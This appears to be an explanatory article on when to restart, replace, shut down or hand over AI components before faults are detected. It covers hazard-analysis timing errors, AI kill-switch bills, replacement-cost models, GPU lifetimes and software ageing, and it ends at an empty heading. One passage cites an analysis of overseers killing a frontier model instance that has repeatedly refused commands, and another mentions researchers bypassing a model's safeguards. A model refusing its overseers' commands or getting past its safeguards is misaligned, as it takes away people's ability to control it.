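# Shutting down, replacing or handing over an AI component before a fault is detected

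## What it means to act before a fault is detected

Proactive action on an AI component means restarting it, replacing it, shutting it down or handing off its work before anyone has detected a fault in it. A component is any replaceable part of a system that contains or runs AI, such as a perception model in a car, the process that serves a chatbot's answers, one session of a coding agent, or an accelerator chip in a data centre. Reactive action is the same step taken after a fault or failure has been detected. Acting early loses useful service from the component and often wastes someone's time, while waiting risks a failure or a long run of errors that nobody notices.

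In a car with a driver-assistance system, for example, a camera behind the windscreen sends images to a neural network, which outputs the positions of lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. A planning program uses these positions to steer and brake. The camera and network together form the perception module, which can become unreliable in several ways. Heat can shift the lens out of calibration, making every distance estimate slightly wrong. A memory leak (memory that a program reserves and fails to release) can slow the software until its outputs arrive late. The module can also become unreliable without changing, if the streets fill with kinds of vehicle that were absent from the training images.

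### From the start of degradation to failure

Suppose the lens is the problem and events happen as follows. The times are invented, but the order is typical of a slow fault.

| Hour of driving | Event | A replacement between this event and the next is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The module enters service in good order | Proactive |
| 400 | Degradation starts: heat begins to shift the lens | Proactive |
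| 460 | Detection: a cross-check against the radar trips an alarm | Reactive |
| 480 | Failure: the car brakes too late for a pedestrian | Reactive |

Replacing a component is proactive if it happens before a fault is detected, even if the component has already started to degrade. Between hours 400 and 460, the camera module has a hidden fault. Its outputs are getting worse, but it still responds normally, with thirty well-formed frames a second. A workshop that replaces the camera at hour 430 is acting proactively, just like one that replaces it at hour 300, when it is still sound, because neither workshop knows of anything alarming.

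Whether a replacement counts as proactive or reactive also depends on the quality of the monitoring. With a tighter alarm limit, the radar check might trip in hour 420, and the replacement in hour 430 would then count as reactive. With no radar in the car, the late braking in hour 480 would be the first sign of the fault, and only a proactive replacement could have prevented it. When a chip suddenly stops working, degradation, detection and failure coincide, so reactive action can limit the damage but cannot prevent the failure.

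Degradation can occur outside the component. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) list as one cause of lost control a rule for choosing actions that was once adequate but becomes inadequate as the controlled process changes or degrades. The car on changed streets is an example, and inspecting its camera or network would reveal no damage.

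### Four actions and three triggers

A restart stops the module's software and starts it again from a clean copy, with the same network. It clears whatever builds up during running, such as leaked memory or corrupted data, but it cannot correct a shifted lens. A replacement puts something else in the module's place, such as a new camera, a retrained network or a standby module. Engineers call restarting, reloading or exchanging a component to return it to a known clean state "rejuvenation". A retrained network fits that description badly because it is a new model and may have new faults.

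A shutdown stops the module, and a fallback takes over from it. The fallback could be a simpler controller that uses only radar and keeps a long following distance, or a safe stop on the hard shoulder. A handoff transfers control to a person, here the driver. "Takeover" refers only to the driver's part in the handoff, which includes looking up, gripping the wheel and working out what the traffic is doing. A car might combine these actions by handing control to the driver, restarting the module while the driver steers, and offering assistance again a minute later.

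The simplest trigger for any of these actions without a detected fault is elapsed time or use. For example, the car restarts the software every night, or the workshop changes the camera after a fixed number of hours. Such a schedule is easy to run because it requires no information about the particular module, but it replaces good and bad cameras after the same number of hours.

Another trigger is a forecast of failure. Software in the car might measure steady growth in memory use since morning and predict that the module will run out in three hours. The outputs still arrive on time, so there is no bad service to detect yet. Engineers may disagree about whether the memory growth is an early sign or a detected fault, and the answer depends on what the module's specification requires.

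The remaining trigger is a shrinking margin for recovery if the module were to fail now. This margin has little to do with the module's health. On an empty motorway, a driver may have ample time to take over after a failure. As the car nears roadworks in fog, the time available shrinks towards the time the driver needs, even though the module is in no worse condition than a minute earlier. The system hands over at that point because the latest safe moment, the last time at which the fallback can start and still prevent the harm, is about to pass.

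### Ways to get the timing wrong

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that safety engineers have used for decades in safety-critical industries, includes a classification of timing errors. An analyst first identifies the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses. The analyst then draws the control structure, showing who or what controls what, and through which actions and feedback. Next, the analyst examines every control action for ways it could be unsafe, and finally looks for scenarios that could lead to those unsafe actions.

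The search through the control actions is the part that bears on timing. An unsafe control action, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines it, is one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Barrett and colleagues give four ways for this to happen: the controller fails to act when action is necessary, acts when it is unnecessary, acts at the wrong time, or keeps the action up for the wrong length of time. Splitting "the wrong time" into its two directions gives the errors that matter most for a restart or a handoff:

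- Never: the camera stays in the car until the late braking in hour 480.
- Needlessly: the workshop changes a camera that would have outlasted the car.
- Too early: the camera did need changing at some point, but the workshop threw away hundreds of good hours, or the car handed over before the driver was ready.
- Too late: the action comes, and the harm comes first.

Needless action is easy to distinguish from early action in principle but very hard in practice, because once a camera is removed from a car, nobody learns when it would have failed. Statisticians call this gap in the record censoring. Because of it, an operator who always acts early collects little evidence on whether acting early was right.

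An action can also last for the wrong length of time, which matters mainly for shutdowns and handoffs. For example, a car may switch off a module because of one hot afternoon and leave it off for a week.

Several groups have now applied the method to AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to the people who oversee a frontier model, who can, among other actions, kill an instance (end one running copy of the model). The analysis treats it as an error to kill the instance after the model has already refused commands several times, or before it is clear that the model is unresponsive.

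On a strict reading, that entry for "too early" covers every proactive shutdown, because a proactive shutdown happens before anything is clear. This doesn't mean that acting early is wrong. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* explains that at this stage the analyst looks only for ways an action could be unsafe, without considering what would cause it or whether safeguards already exist. The resulting list can show that acting too early and acting too late are both unsafe, but choosing the right moment also requires an estimate of how likely and how serious each error is.

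The same analysis includes an example of the drawbacks of caution. The software around a model, called the scaffold layer in the analysis, can ask a human auditor to check a suspicious solution. The check is useless if the request arrives after the solution has run, but work piles up if the software holds the request open too long. Human attention is the scarce resource here, as it is when a car keeps asking a driver to take over.

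*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), which analyses a neural-network controller with a safety mechanism that acts while the controller runs, extends the classification from control actions to feedback. In a handoff, a driver who responds instantly to a late warning is still late, and the error lies in the warning. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) found that, for AI systems, whether an action came too early or too late often depended more on the social and technical setting together than on timing in the narrow technical sense. For example, ten seconds' notice is generous for a driver who is watching the road, but it may not be for one who has just turned round to a crying child.

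### Emergency kill switches

Public debate about switching off AI mostly concerns emergency "kill switches", which are reactive because they respond to a danger that someone has already seen. A passenger who hits the stop button because the car is heading for a wall is reacting, however fast. A shutdown can be reactive even when the system seems to be working. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two new Anthropic models, and the company suspended them for all users because it could not verify nationality in real time. The models had not broken down. But according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said that the order followed a report of researchers bypassing one model's safeguards, so the suspension was a reaction to a fault that someone had already found.

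The kill-switch proposals of 2026 follow the same pattern, and none was law in early December. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to stop them, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the thresholds are more than $100 million in computing costs for training and, where an operator offers the system to others, at least $500 million earned from it in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. On 26 November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, describes two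 further bills from September, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on standards for controlling AI agents, and the AI Emergency Button Act. On 4 December Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus in Congress on what a final law should contain. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on a kill switch in September. The resulting recommendations, presented on 18 November in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would let the state order an immediate shutdown. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations are not binding, and the state does not currently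 have this power. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

California's wording comes closest to proactive action, because an imminent threat has not yet caused harm. But it still requires evidence that the particular system is dangerous. A nightly restart needs no such evidence, so it must be justified by something other than an emergency.

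### The case for acting early

That justification has four premises. They have to hold together, for the same component and the same action.

1. A failure costs more than a planned action. Changing the camera overnight costs a part and an hour of labour. Changing it after a failure costs the same part and the same hour, plus a tow truck, repairs to whatever the car hit, and possibly an injury. Engineers write the planned cost as c_p and the failure cost as c_f, and the premise says that c_f is the larger. The sum includes losses that fall on other people, such as the pedestrian.

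2. Waiting adds expected loss. This can come about in two ways. The hazard rate may rise, which means that the chance of failing in the next short interval, given survival until now, grows as the component runs. A lens mount that loosens a little with every hot day behaves like this. Alternatively, faults may stay hidden. The risk of a new fault can then be perfectly constant, and waiting still costs something, because the module may already be faulty and every further hour adds another hour of wrong distances.

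3. The replacement or fallback does better. The comparison is with the module as it stands, and it covers the whole period in which the substitute is in charge, including the awkward beginning. A new camera needs correct calibration. A retrained network has to recognise pedestrians at least as well as the old one did. A driver has to drive better than the module would have driven over the same stretch of road, starting from whatever the driver was doing when the request came.

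4. There is time to complete the transfer. At 100 kilometres an hour a car covers about 28 metres a second, so a restart that takes five seconds means 140 metres without perception unless something else fills in. A driver needs time as well. Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to overcome where human controllers and AI work at different speeds. An action that starts after the latest safe moment fails on this premise even if the other three are true.

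How much each premise matters depends on the action. For an overnight restart in a parked car, time and the fallback hardly matter because nobody is driving. The remaining question is whether the restart clears anything that would otherwise have caused harm. A handoff at speed depends most on the driver and the seconds available.

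## The cost of acting early against the cost of acting late

A failure may well cost more than a planned action, but that alone doesn't determine when to act. If changing a camera after a failure costs ten times as much as changing it in time, the best policy could be to change it every month, every ten years or never, depending on how its hazard rate changes with age. In *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies*, Barlow and Hunter (1960) combined costs and hazard in a model that engineers still start from, and which Barlow later developed with the statistician Frank Proschan.

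### The age-replacement model

The operator chooses only an age, T, and replaces the component when it reaches that age or fails, whichever comes first. In the model, every replacement is as good as new and takes no time, and the operator notices every failure at once.

Write S(t) for the survival function, the probability that a new component is still working at age t. A cycle runs from one replacement to the next. With probability S(T) the component reaches age T and the cycle costs c_p. Otherwise it fails first and the cycle costs c_f. The average length of a cycle is the integral of S from 0 to T, because the component is still running at each moment t with probability S(t), and adding up these probabilities gives the average running time. Over many cycles, total cost divided by total time settles at the average cost of a cycle divided by its average length, a result known as the renewal-reward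 theorem. The long-run cost per hour is therefore:

C(T) = [c_p S(T) + c_f (1 − S(T))] / ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt

Barlow and Hunter maximised the share of time a system is up. Their version follows if c_p and c_f are measured in hours of downtime instead of money.

To find the best T, consider an operator whose component has just reached age T and who could wait a little longer. Waiting one more hour risks a failure, with probability of about h(T), where h is the hazard rate. A failure would cost c_f − c_p more than acting now, so the hour adds an expected loss of (c_f − c_p) h(T). In return, the operator puts off the next cycle by an hour, which is worth the average cost of an hour, C(T). Waiting pays as long as the expected loss is the smaller of the two, and the best T is the age at which they become equal. Putting the formula for C(T) into that equation and rearranging gives:

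h(T) ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt − (1 − S(T)) = c_p / (c_f − c_p)

The right side is fixed, while the left side starts at zero and grows only while the hazard rises. If the hazard rises without limit, the two sides meet exactly once, so there is a single best replacement age, as *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026) notes. If the hazard rises and then levels off, they may never meet. Early replacement is then worthwhile only if the final hazard is more than c_f / (c_f − c_p) times the average failure rate (one divided by the mean life). That threshold is about 11% above the average rate when a failure costs ten times as much as a planned replacement, and double the average rate when it costs twice as much.

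### A worked example

Engineers often describe lifetimes with the Weibull distribution. Its hazard falls with age if the shape parameter is below 1, stays constant if it is 1, and rises if it is above 1. The scale parameter stretches the curve in time.

A component whose lifetime follows a Weibull distribution with shape 2 and scale 100 hours has the survival function S(t) = exp(−(t/100)²), a hazard of h(t) = t/5,000 per hour, and a mean life of 88.6 hours. If a planned replacement costs 1 unit and a failure costs 10, an operator who always waits for the failure pays, on average, 10 units every 88.6 hours, or 0.113 units per hour.

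With these costs, the right side of the condition is 1/9, or 0.111. The left side rises from 0.089 at T = 30 hours to 0.156 at 40 hours, and equals 0.111 at 33.6 hours. At that age S is 0.893, so about one component in nine fails before its planned replacement. The average cycle costs 0.893 × 1 + 0.107 × 10 = 1.96 units and lasts 32.4 hours. That is 0.061 units per hour, a little over half the hourly cost of running to failure.

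Over a thousand hours, this policy reduces failures from about 11 to just over 3. It also requires 27 or 28 planned replacements, so the operator handles nearly three times as many components as before.

Any replacement age between 25 and 45 hours gives a cost within about 4% of the minimum. Outside this range, replacing too early is worse than replacing too late. Replacing at 100 hours, three times the best age, costs 0.090 per hour, which is still less than running to failure. Replacing at 10 hours costs 0.109, only slightly less than running to failure, and replacing at 5 hours costs 0.205, nearly twice as much as running to failure.

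The best age at which to replace the component also depends on how much worse a failure is than a planned replacement. The table uses the same component, with the cost of a planned replacement still set at 1.

| Failure cost | Best age (hours) | Cost per hour at the best age | Cost per hour when running to failure | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 109 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 3% |
| 5 | 51 | 0.041 | 0.056 | 28% |
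| 10 | 34 | 0.061 | 0.113 | 46% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.199 | 1.128 | 82% |

In the top row, the best age is longer than the mean life. About 70% of the components fail before they reach it, so a schedule brings little benefit. At higher ratios, the best age is close to 100 × √(c_p / (c_f − c_p)), so it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the failure cost. An operator who underestimates the cost of a failure by a factor of four will therefore wait about twice as long as is best.

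The best replacement age can depend as much on the choice of lifetime model as on the costs. *Unified Modelling of Infrastructure Asset Performance Deterioration* (2025) compares two models of how infrastructure deteriorates. One gives a best replacement age of 45 years and the other gives 59.

### Hazards that stay level or fall

Now give the component a constant hazard and keep its mean life at 88.6 hours. Writing λ for the hazard, the cost formula simplifies to:

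C(T) = λ c_f + λ c_p / (e^(λT) − 1)

The first term is the cost of running to failure. The second is the cost of planned replacements, which is always positive and shrinks as T grows, so the best policy is never to replace early. Replacing at 34 hours, the best age in the earlier example, would now raise the cost from 0.113 to 0.137 per hour. It would prevent no failures on average, because a component that has survived 34 hours is as good as a new one. Never replacing early remains the best policy however expensive a failure is, provided the operator sees failures at once. Hidden faults change the result and require a different formula.

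When the hazard falls with age, early replacement raises the average cost. If the shape is one half and the mean life is again 88.6 hours, replacing at 34 hours costs 0.324 per hour, almost three times as much as leaving the component alone. This is because the operator keeps removing components that have survived their dangerous early period and installing new ones that have not. Denardo and Fox (1966) proved in *Nonoptimality of Planned Replacement in Intervals of Decreasing Failure Rate* that the best planned replacement age is never one at which the hazard is falling, whether the operator minimises average cost or total discounted cost.

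Computing hardware tends to combine all these shapes. *AIReSim* (2026), which simulates failures in AI clusters, describes the usual "bathtub" curve, in which the hazard is high at first because of manufacturing defects, then low and flat while failures are mostly random, and high again as parts wear out. Planned replacement makes sense only during the final rise. Replacing parts during the flat period swaps proven hardware for new hardware that still has to go through the high-hazard early period.

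Early failures do appear in field data. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, an academic supercomputer with 1,168 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. Memory errors that the chip had failed to contain made up 61% of the errors they analysed on its older GPU models. Only four chips produced these errors, overwhelmingly while the machine was still in testing. Stress-testing new chips before they enter service removes many such defects and makes a later replacement less risky. But *AIReSim* warns that modern hardware is becoming harder to test thoroughly at this stage. It is a separate empirical question whether models, serving software and agents have a rising hazard at all.

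### When the average failure cost misleads

The formula uses only the average cost of a failure. If 99 failures in 100 cost 2 units and the remaining one costs 802, the average is still 10 and the best age is still 34 hours.

But the operator has to learn this average from experience. A component position that runs continuously on the 34-hour schedule has about 29 failures a year, and there is a 75% chance that none of them is the high-cost kind. The records would then show a failure cost of 2, for which the formula gives a best age of 109 hours. If the operator moved to that schedule, the actual cost would be 0.093 per hour, 50% more than before, and the operator might not find out for years.

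Even when the average cost is calculated correctly, minimising it can be the wrong goal. The formula spreads costs over an endless series of cycles, but thousands of later low-cost cycles do not make up for a failure that kills someone or bankrupts the operator. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, notes that a shared power line or a bad software update can disable many computing units in space together, and that the chance of losing the whole mission depends on how such losses are distributed and linked, as well as on their mean.

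One remedy is to set a limit on the chance of failure and accept the resulting cost. In the Weibull example, a limit of 1% per cycle means replacing the component after 10 hours. A thousand hours contain about a hundred such cycles, so the operator should still expect one failure in that time. To reduce this to one failure in 10,000 hours, the operator would have to replace the component every hour, at almost nine times the cost of running to failure. If the harm from a failure is that serious, a second component running alongside the first, or a better fallback, is likely to be a cheaper way to prevent it.

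### What belongs in the two costs

As in the camera example, the maintenance model in *Risk or Replace* (Moradi, Drent and colleagues, 2026) defines the cost of a failure as the planned cost plus an extra amount, so the operator has to ask what a failure adds.

Planned replacement of a chip in a data centre interrupts service. Cui and colleagues report that Delta's staff reset a whole node (a server with several GPUs) even when only one chip has a problem. The staff first let running jobs finish while admitting no new ones, and the procedure can take up to 48 hours. Replacement also requires a technician's time, a new part and tests of that part. For a retrained model, testing may take the most resources. Restarting a coding agent discards whatever it worked out during the session but did not write down.

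Adding the old component's unused life to c_p would count it twice, because replacing early already shortens the cycle over which the operator spreads the cost. Moradi and colleagues also mention the raw materials, energy and waste involved in replacing parts that still work. An operator who cares about these can add them to c_p.

A failure also destroys work, and in AI training the loss can be far more than one chip's work. The chips in a large training run operate in step, so a single failure can stop the entire job, which then has to resume from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's record of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, while it trained its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 GPUs. If a fault lost only ten minutes of the full cluster's work, the loss would be about 2,700 chip-hours.

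The operator can reduce such losses without predicting or pre-empting failures, by saving checkpoints more often or keeping spare machines ready. Cui and colleagues cite checkpointing overheads of up to 40%, and they estimate that covering GPU failures would take 5–20% extra capacity, which in their example comes to over $1 million a month. But both measures bring c_f closer to c_p, and the table shows that the case for early replacement weakens quickly as the two get closer. If a chatbot's serving process restarts by itself within seconds while identical copies handle its traffic, its failure may do no more harm than a planned restart. Restarting it early would then gain nothing under this model.

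Some losses occur whether the component is replaced before or after a failure, but their size differs. A weaker fallback runs for a while in both cases, but after a failure it takes over without preparation and often runs for longer. People lose trust in a car that has hit something, but they also lose patience with one that hands over control every few minutes. Harm to third parties is the loss most likely to be missing from c_f, because the operator may never have to pay for it.

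### Replacement ages for AI chips

Chips can wear out in large numbers. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 18,688 GPUs and at first lost about one a week. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, report that failures began to climb in 2015, until the machine was losing an average of 12 nodes a day. The laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* traces the failures to corrosion of a resistor on the circuit boards. By July 2017 the laboratory had replaced 9,500 GPUs, choosing those most likely to fail according to Nvidia's model, which was based on age, location and exposure to heat. It could not replace them all, because Nvidia no longer made the part.

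The replacements helped less than they might have, because large jobs ran on a mixture of old and new GPUs and any single failure could stop a job. Zimmer and colleagues estimated, using a simplified calculation, that a job on 4,000 nodes would run for an average of 11 hours between failures with only old GPUs, 18.5 hours with half old and half new, and 57 hours with only new ones. Replacing the first half of a job's GPUs therefore brings only a small part of the benefit, so the laboratory steered large jobs towards the new GPUs.

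Titan's trouble came from a defective part, and newer chips seem to last much longer. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, an investor's analysis, Zeoli (2026) counts six physical replacements among 1,056 of Delta's GPUs, or less than 1% a year. The records for the newest of these GPUs cover only 146 days, which is too short to reveal wear. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats an anonymous claim that heavily used GPUs last one to three years, but it also reports a named Google executive's statement that the company's own seven- and eight-year-old AI chips are still fully in use. The executive's statement is better evidence that chips can last that long, but it doesn't show how many chips of that age are no longer in use.

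If wear is slow, obsolescence may set the date. Turyshev argues that performance per watt often decides when to replace computing hardware, and therefore includes the opportunity cost of running obsolete equipment in c_p. Since this cost grows with age, it is easier to handle as a running cost, in the way that Moradi and colleagues treat deteriorating performance. Let w(t) be the yearly disadvantage of a chip of age t compared with the newest one. If the hazard is constant, the best age satisfies:

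∫₀ᵀ [w(T) − w(t)] S(t) dt = c_p

The cost of a failure doesn't affect the best replacement date, because replacing the chip early does nothing to prevent a failure. For a chip that rarely fails and whose disadvantage grows by a steady amount a each year, the best age to replace it is roughly √(2c_p / a). If replacing a chip costs $40,000 (c_p) and its disadvantage grows by $5,000 a year, the best age is four years. If progress slows and the disadvantage grows by only $1,250 a year, the best age is eight years.

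Turyshev also uses four years as the reference interval for replacing computing hardware in a one-megawatt orbital data centre. His plan has 323–349 scheduled replacements a year across all types of component, compared with about 70 caused by failures or limited life. The hazard rates behind these figures are design assumptions, since nobody has run such a centre. Replacing whole nodes every four years would require launching 12.5 tonnes a year, compared with 1.25 tonnes for replacing only the computing cartridges inside them.

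The same trade-off arises when an operator counts carbon emissions instead of money. *Sustainable Processing-in-DRAM Integration and Replacement for Transformer Inference Servers* (2026) weighs the emissions from making new parts against the extra electricity that ageing ones use. It assumes that with each year of age, processors take 6% longer to do the same work and memory chips take 11.5% longer. The memory units it studies, which have built-in processors, account for only about 2.5% of the emissions from making a server, so replacing them separately is realistic.

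The recommended and actual ages for replacing hardware vary widely. *CEO-DC* (2025) cites a recommendation to upgrade GPUs every two years, because their energy efficiency improves fast, and ordinary processors every four. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) puts the usual phase-out of data-centre GPUs at about three years. At the French supercomputer Jean Zay, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), GPUs do intensive work for five or six years and lighter work for several more. Zeoli notes that the large cloud companies withdrew three older Nvidia models between seven and nine years after launch, and that they withdrew none of them because the chips had stopped working.

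Part of this spread depends on which resource is scarce. If power or floor space is limited, an old chip takes up capacity that a better one could use, and its disadvantage grows with every new generation. If chips themselves are scarce, the operator can keep the old one and add the new one beside it. Chip shortages have been common lately. In October 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, was worth more than it had been a year earlier because computing power was still short (Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). Zeoli calculates that a six-year-old A100, the H100's predecessor, still rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run.

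A server's accounting life is a poor guide to when to replace it. Meta spreads the cost of most of its servers over 5.5 years, but that figure affects its reported profit, and Meta can retire the servers earlier or later. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, argues that the decision to keep or replace a chip should depend on what it will still earn inside the business. By that measure, a chip that runs perfectly can be economically obsolete, and a shortage can make it worth keeping again.

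## Does the risk of failure rise with running time?

When failures are detected immediately, early replacement lowers costs only if the failure rate rises with age. Chips can wear out over years, but a serving process or a coding agent's session lasts for hours or weeks, and its program and model normally don't change during that time. Any increase in its failure rate has to come from something that builds up while it runs.

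### Software ageing

Long-running programs tend to slow down, hang or crash, which engineers call software ageing. *A comprehensive model for software rejuvenation* (Vaidyanathan and Trivedi, 2005) attributes this to corrupted data, accumulating numerical errors and the exhaustion of resources such as memory. A restart leaves the underlying bug in place, but it is useful to operators who cannot fix the bug, for example because they have no access to the source code.

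The term "rejuvenation" comes from AT&T Bell Laboratories. In *Software rejuvenation* (1995), Huang, Kintala and colleagues there proposed restarting servers when they are least busy, and restarting long calculations from an earlier checkpoint. AT&T used the technique in a system that collected telephone billing data.

In one model, software starts in a clean state, later enters a failure-prone state, and can fail only from there. *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, by Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, generalises this model and works out the best time to restart. If the failure rate in the failure-prone state is constant, the operator should restart either as soon as the software enters that state or not at all.

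That rule assumes that the operator can see the change of state. If the operator knows only how long the program has been running, the hazard rises with time, because a program that has run longer is more likely to have left the clean state. If the program leaves each state at a constant rate, after ten days on average, the hazard rises from zero towards twice the average failure rate. Scheduled restarts are then worthwhile if a failure costs more than twice as much as a restart. If the failure-prone state instead lasts only one day on average, the hazard levels off 10% above the average rate, and scheduled restarts aren't worthwhile even when a failure costs ten times as much as a restart.

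### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a General Accounting Office audit for the US Congress, attributes the failure to a timing error that grew as the battery's computer ran. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and lost some precision when it converted the count for tracking calculations. It used the result to predict the range gate, the area where the radar should look next for a missile. The longer the computer had been running, the further the range gate moved from the target.

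After a Patriot battery had run for 8 hours, its range gate had shifted by about 55 metres, or 20% of the gate. After about 20 hours the shift would reach 50%, and the battery could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and its range gate had shifted by 687 metres.

A reboot would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Rebooting every eight hours would have interrupted protection for at most four and a half minutes a day.

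The Army knew about the drift, having received the 8-hour figure from Israel on 11 February. On 21 February it warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it did not specify a number of hours. Officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose targets, and they had not used the Israeli data to work out how long that was. The calculation was simple because the shift grew in proportion to time. A 20% shift after 8 hours meant a 50% shift after 20 hours. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

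### Memory leaks in language-model servers

The Patriot's computer had a fault that made failure against a Scud certain after a known running time. The software that serves language models also runs continuously, but the best measurements so far show much milder ageing. In *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, Cotroneo and Cukic (2026) ran six 36-hour tests using the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the same type of GPU, but different software around the model.

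The main comparison covered three deployments. One used vLLM, a widely used serving program, by itself. Another ran an older vLLM engine inside Triton, Nvidia's general-purpose server for AI models. The third was a basic server built with the PyTorch library, which handled one request at a time. Requests to these three deployments arrived at random intervals, at an average of 85% of the highest rate each had sustained in a short calibration. Three further tests ran the basic server at low load, the older vLLM engine without Triton, and the newer engine inside Triton.

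Cotroneo and Cukic recorded about 34 measures per test, including memory use, response times and errors. Memory readings taken five seconds apart are almost identical, and treating them as independent can make noise look like a trend. They therefore used a version of the Mann–Kendall test, which checks whether later readings tend to be higher than earlier ones, that corrects for this similarity. They estimated the rate of growth with the Theil–Sen method, which takes the median slope across pairs of readings. They accepted a trend only if the Mann–Kendall test detected one and the 95% confidence interval for the slope excluded zero. They also adjusted for having run about 200 trend tests, some of which would detect a trend by chance.

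Memory use grew in every deployment. The last column shows how long each would take to fill one gigabyte at the measured rate.

| Deployment | Target load (requests per second) | Memory growth (KB per hour) | Time to fill 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vLLM engine alone | 2.55 | 1.8 | 63 years |
| New vLLM engine in Triton | 1.75 | 5.9 | 19 years |
| Old vLLM engine alone | 0.80 | 13 | 9 years |
| Basic server, overloaded | 0.17 | 31 | 4 years |
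| Basic server, low load | 0.05 | 103 | 13 months |
| Old vLLM engine in Triton | 2.17 | 157 | 9 months |

Since the model was the same throughout, the large differences suggest that the leaks are in the surrounding software. The basic server leaked more at low load than when overloaded, so its leak seems to depend more on elapsed time than on the number of requests. But Cotroneo and Cukic ran each configuration only once, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact rates. For example, the confidence interval for the new vLLM engine runs from 0.7 to 23.8 KB per hour.

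Users would have noticed almost no change, because response times, throughput and the share of dropped requests stayed essentially flat. The main exception was the new vLLM engine alone, whose median response time rose by about 5 milliseconds an hour. Over 36 hours, that adds about 2% to a response time of roughly eight seconds. GPU memory showed no significant trend in any test.

These figures give little reason to restart a server within a month. Even the fastest leak adds only about 110 MB in 30 days. That leak would take six months to fill a spare gigabyte at 228 KB per hour, the top of its confidence interval. A steady leak also does little harm until memory is nearly full, so restarting every night would interrupt service and reload the model for almost no benefit.

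A longer test could change this conclusion. The old engine's memory use in Triton grew in sudden steps of several megabytes, and 36 hours is too short to show whether the steps become larger or more frequent. Real traffic also comes in bursts, which the test did not reproduce. An operator using a different model or server would need to measure the leak in that setup before choosing a restart interval.

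### Applications written by language models

Language models also write services that people leave running, and some of these leak memory much faster. Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025), in *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, used the code generator Bolt to create four JavaScript applications and ran each under load for 50 hours. Memory use grew in all four tests, with the largest increase, about 1.5 GB, in an application for managing credit-card passwords. At the estimated rate of 38 MB per hour, it would fill the test machine's 16 GB in a little over two weeks. Restarting that application weekly would be sensible until someone fixed the code.

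*Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found slower growth in memory use. It tested four kinds of application, each in JavaScript, Python and Rust, for 48 hours. Memory use grew significantly in 11 of the 12 cases, by 1.3 to 4.4 MB per hour. In the JavaScript credit-card application it grew by 1.9 MB per hour, a twentieth of the earlier rate, perhaps partly because the newer tests sent requests less often. In seven cases response times and throughput also worsened, though often by very little.

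Both studies measured the memory use of the whole server, so some of the growth may have come from the operating system. But the 2026 study found plausible causes in the code, such as lists of records that only grow and temporary files that remain after an error. A restart would empty a list held in memory but would not delete files or database records.

Human-written software has the same problem. The 2026 study also tested open-source Python programs that people had written for three of the four tasks. In all three cases, their memory use grew faster than that of the generated Python versions. For image conversion, the human-written program's memory use grew by 8.2 MB per hour, compared with 3.7 MB for the generated one. These results give no reason to restart generated applications more often just because a model wrote them. They also don't show that language models write more durable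 code, because the programs were not exact equivalents.

### Wear in hardware

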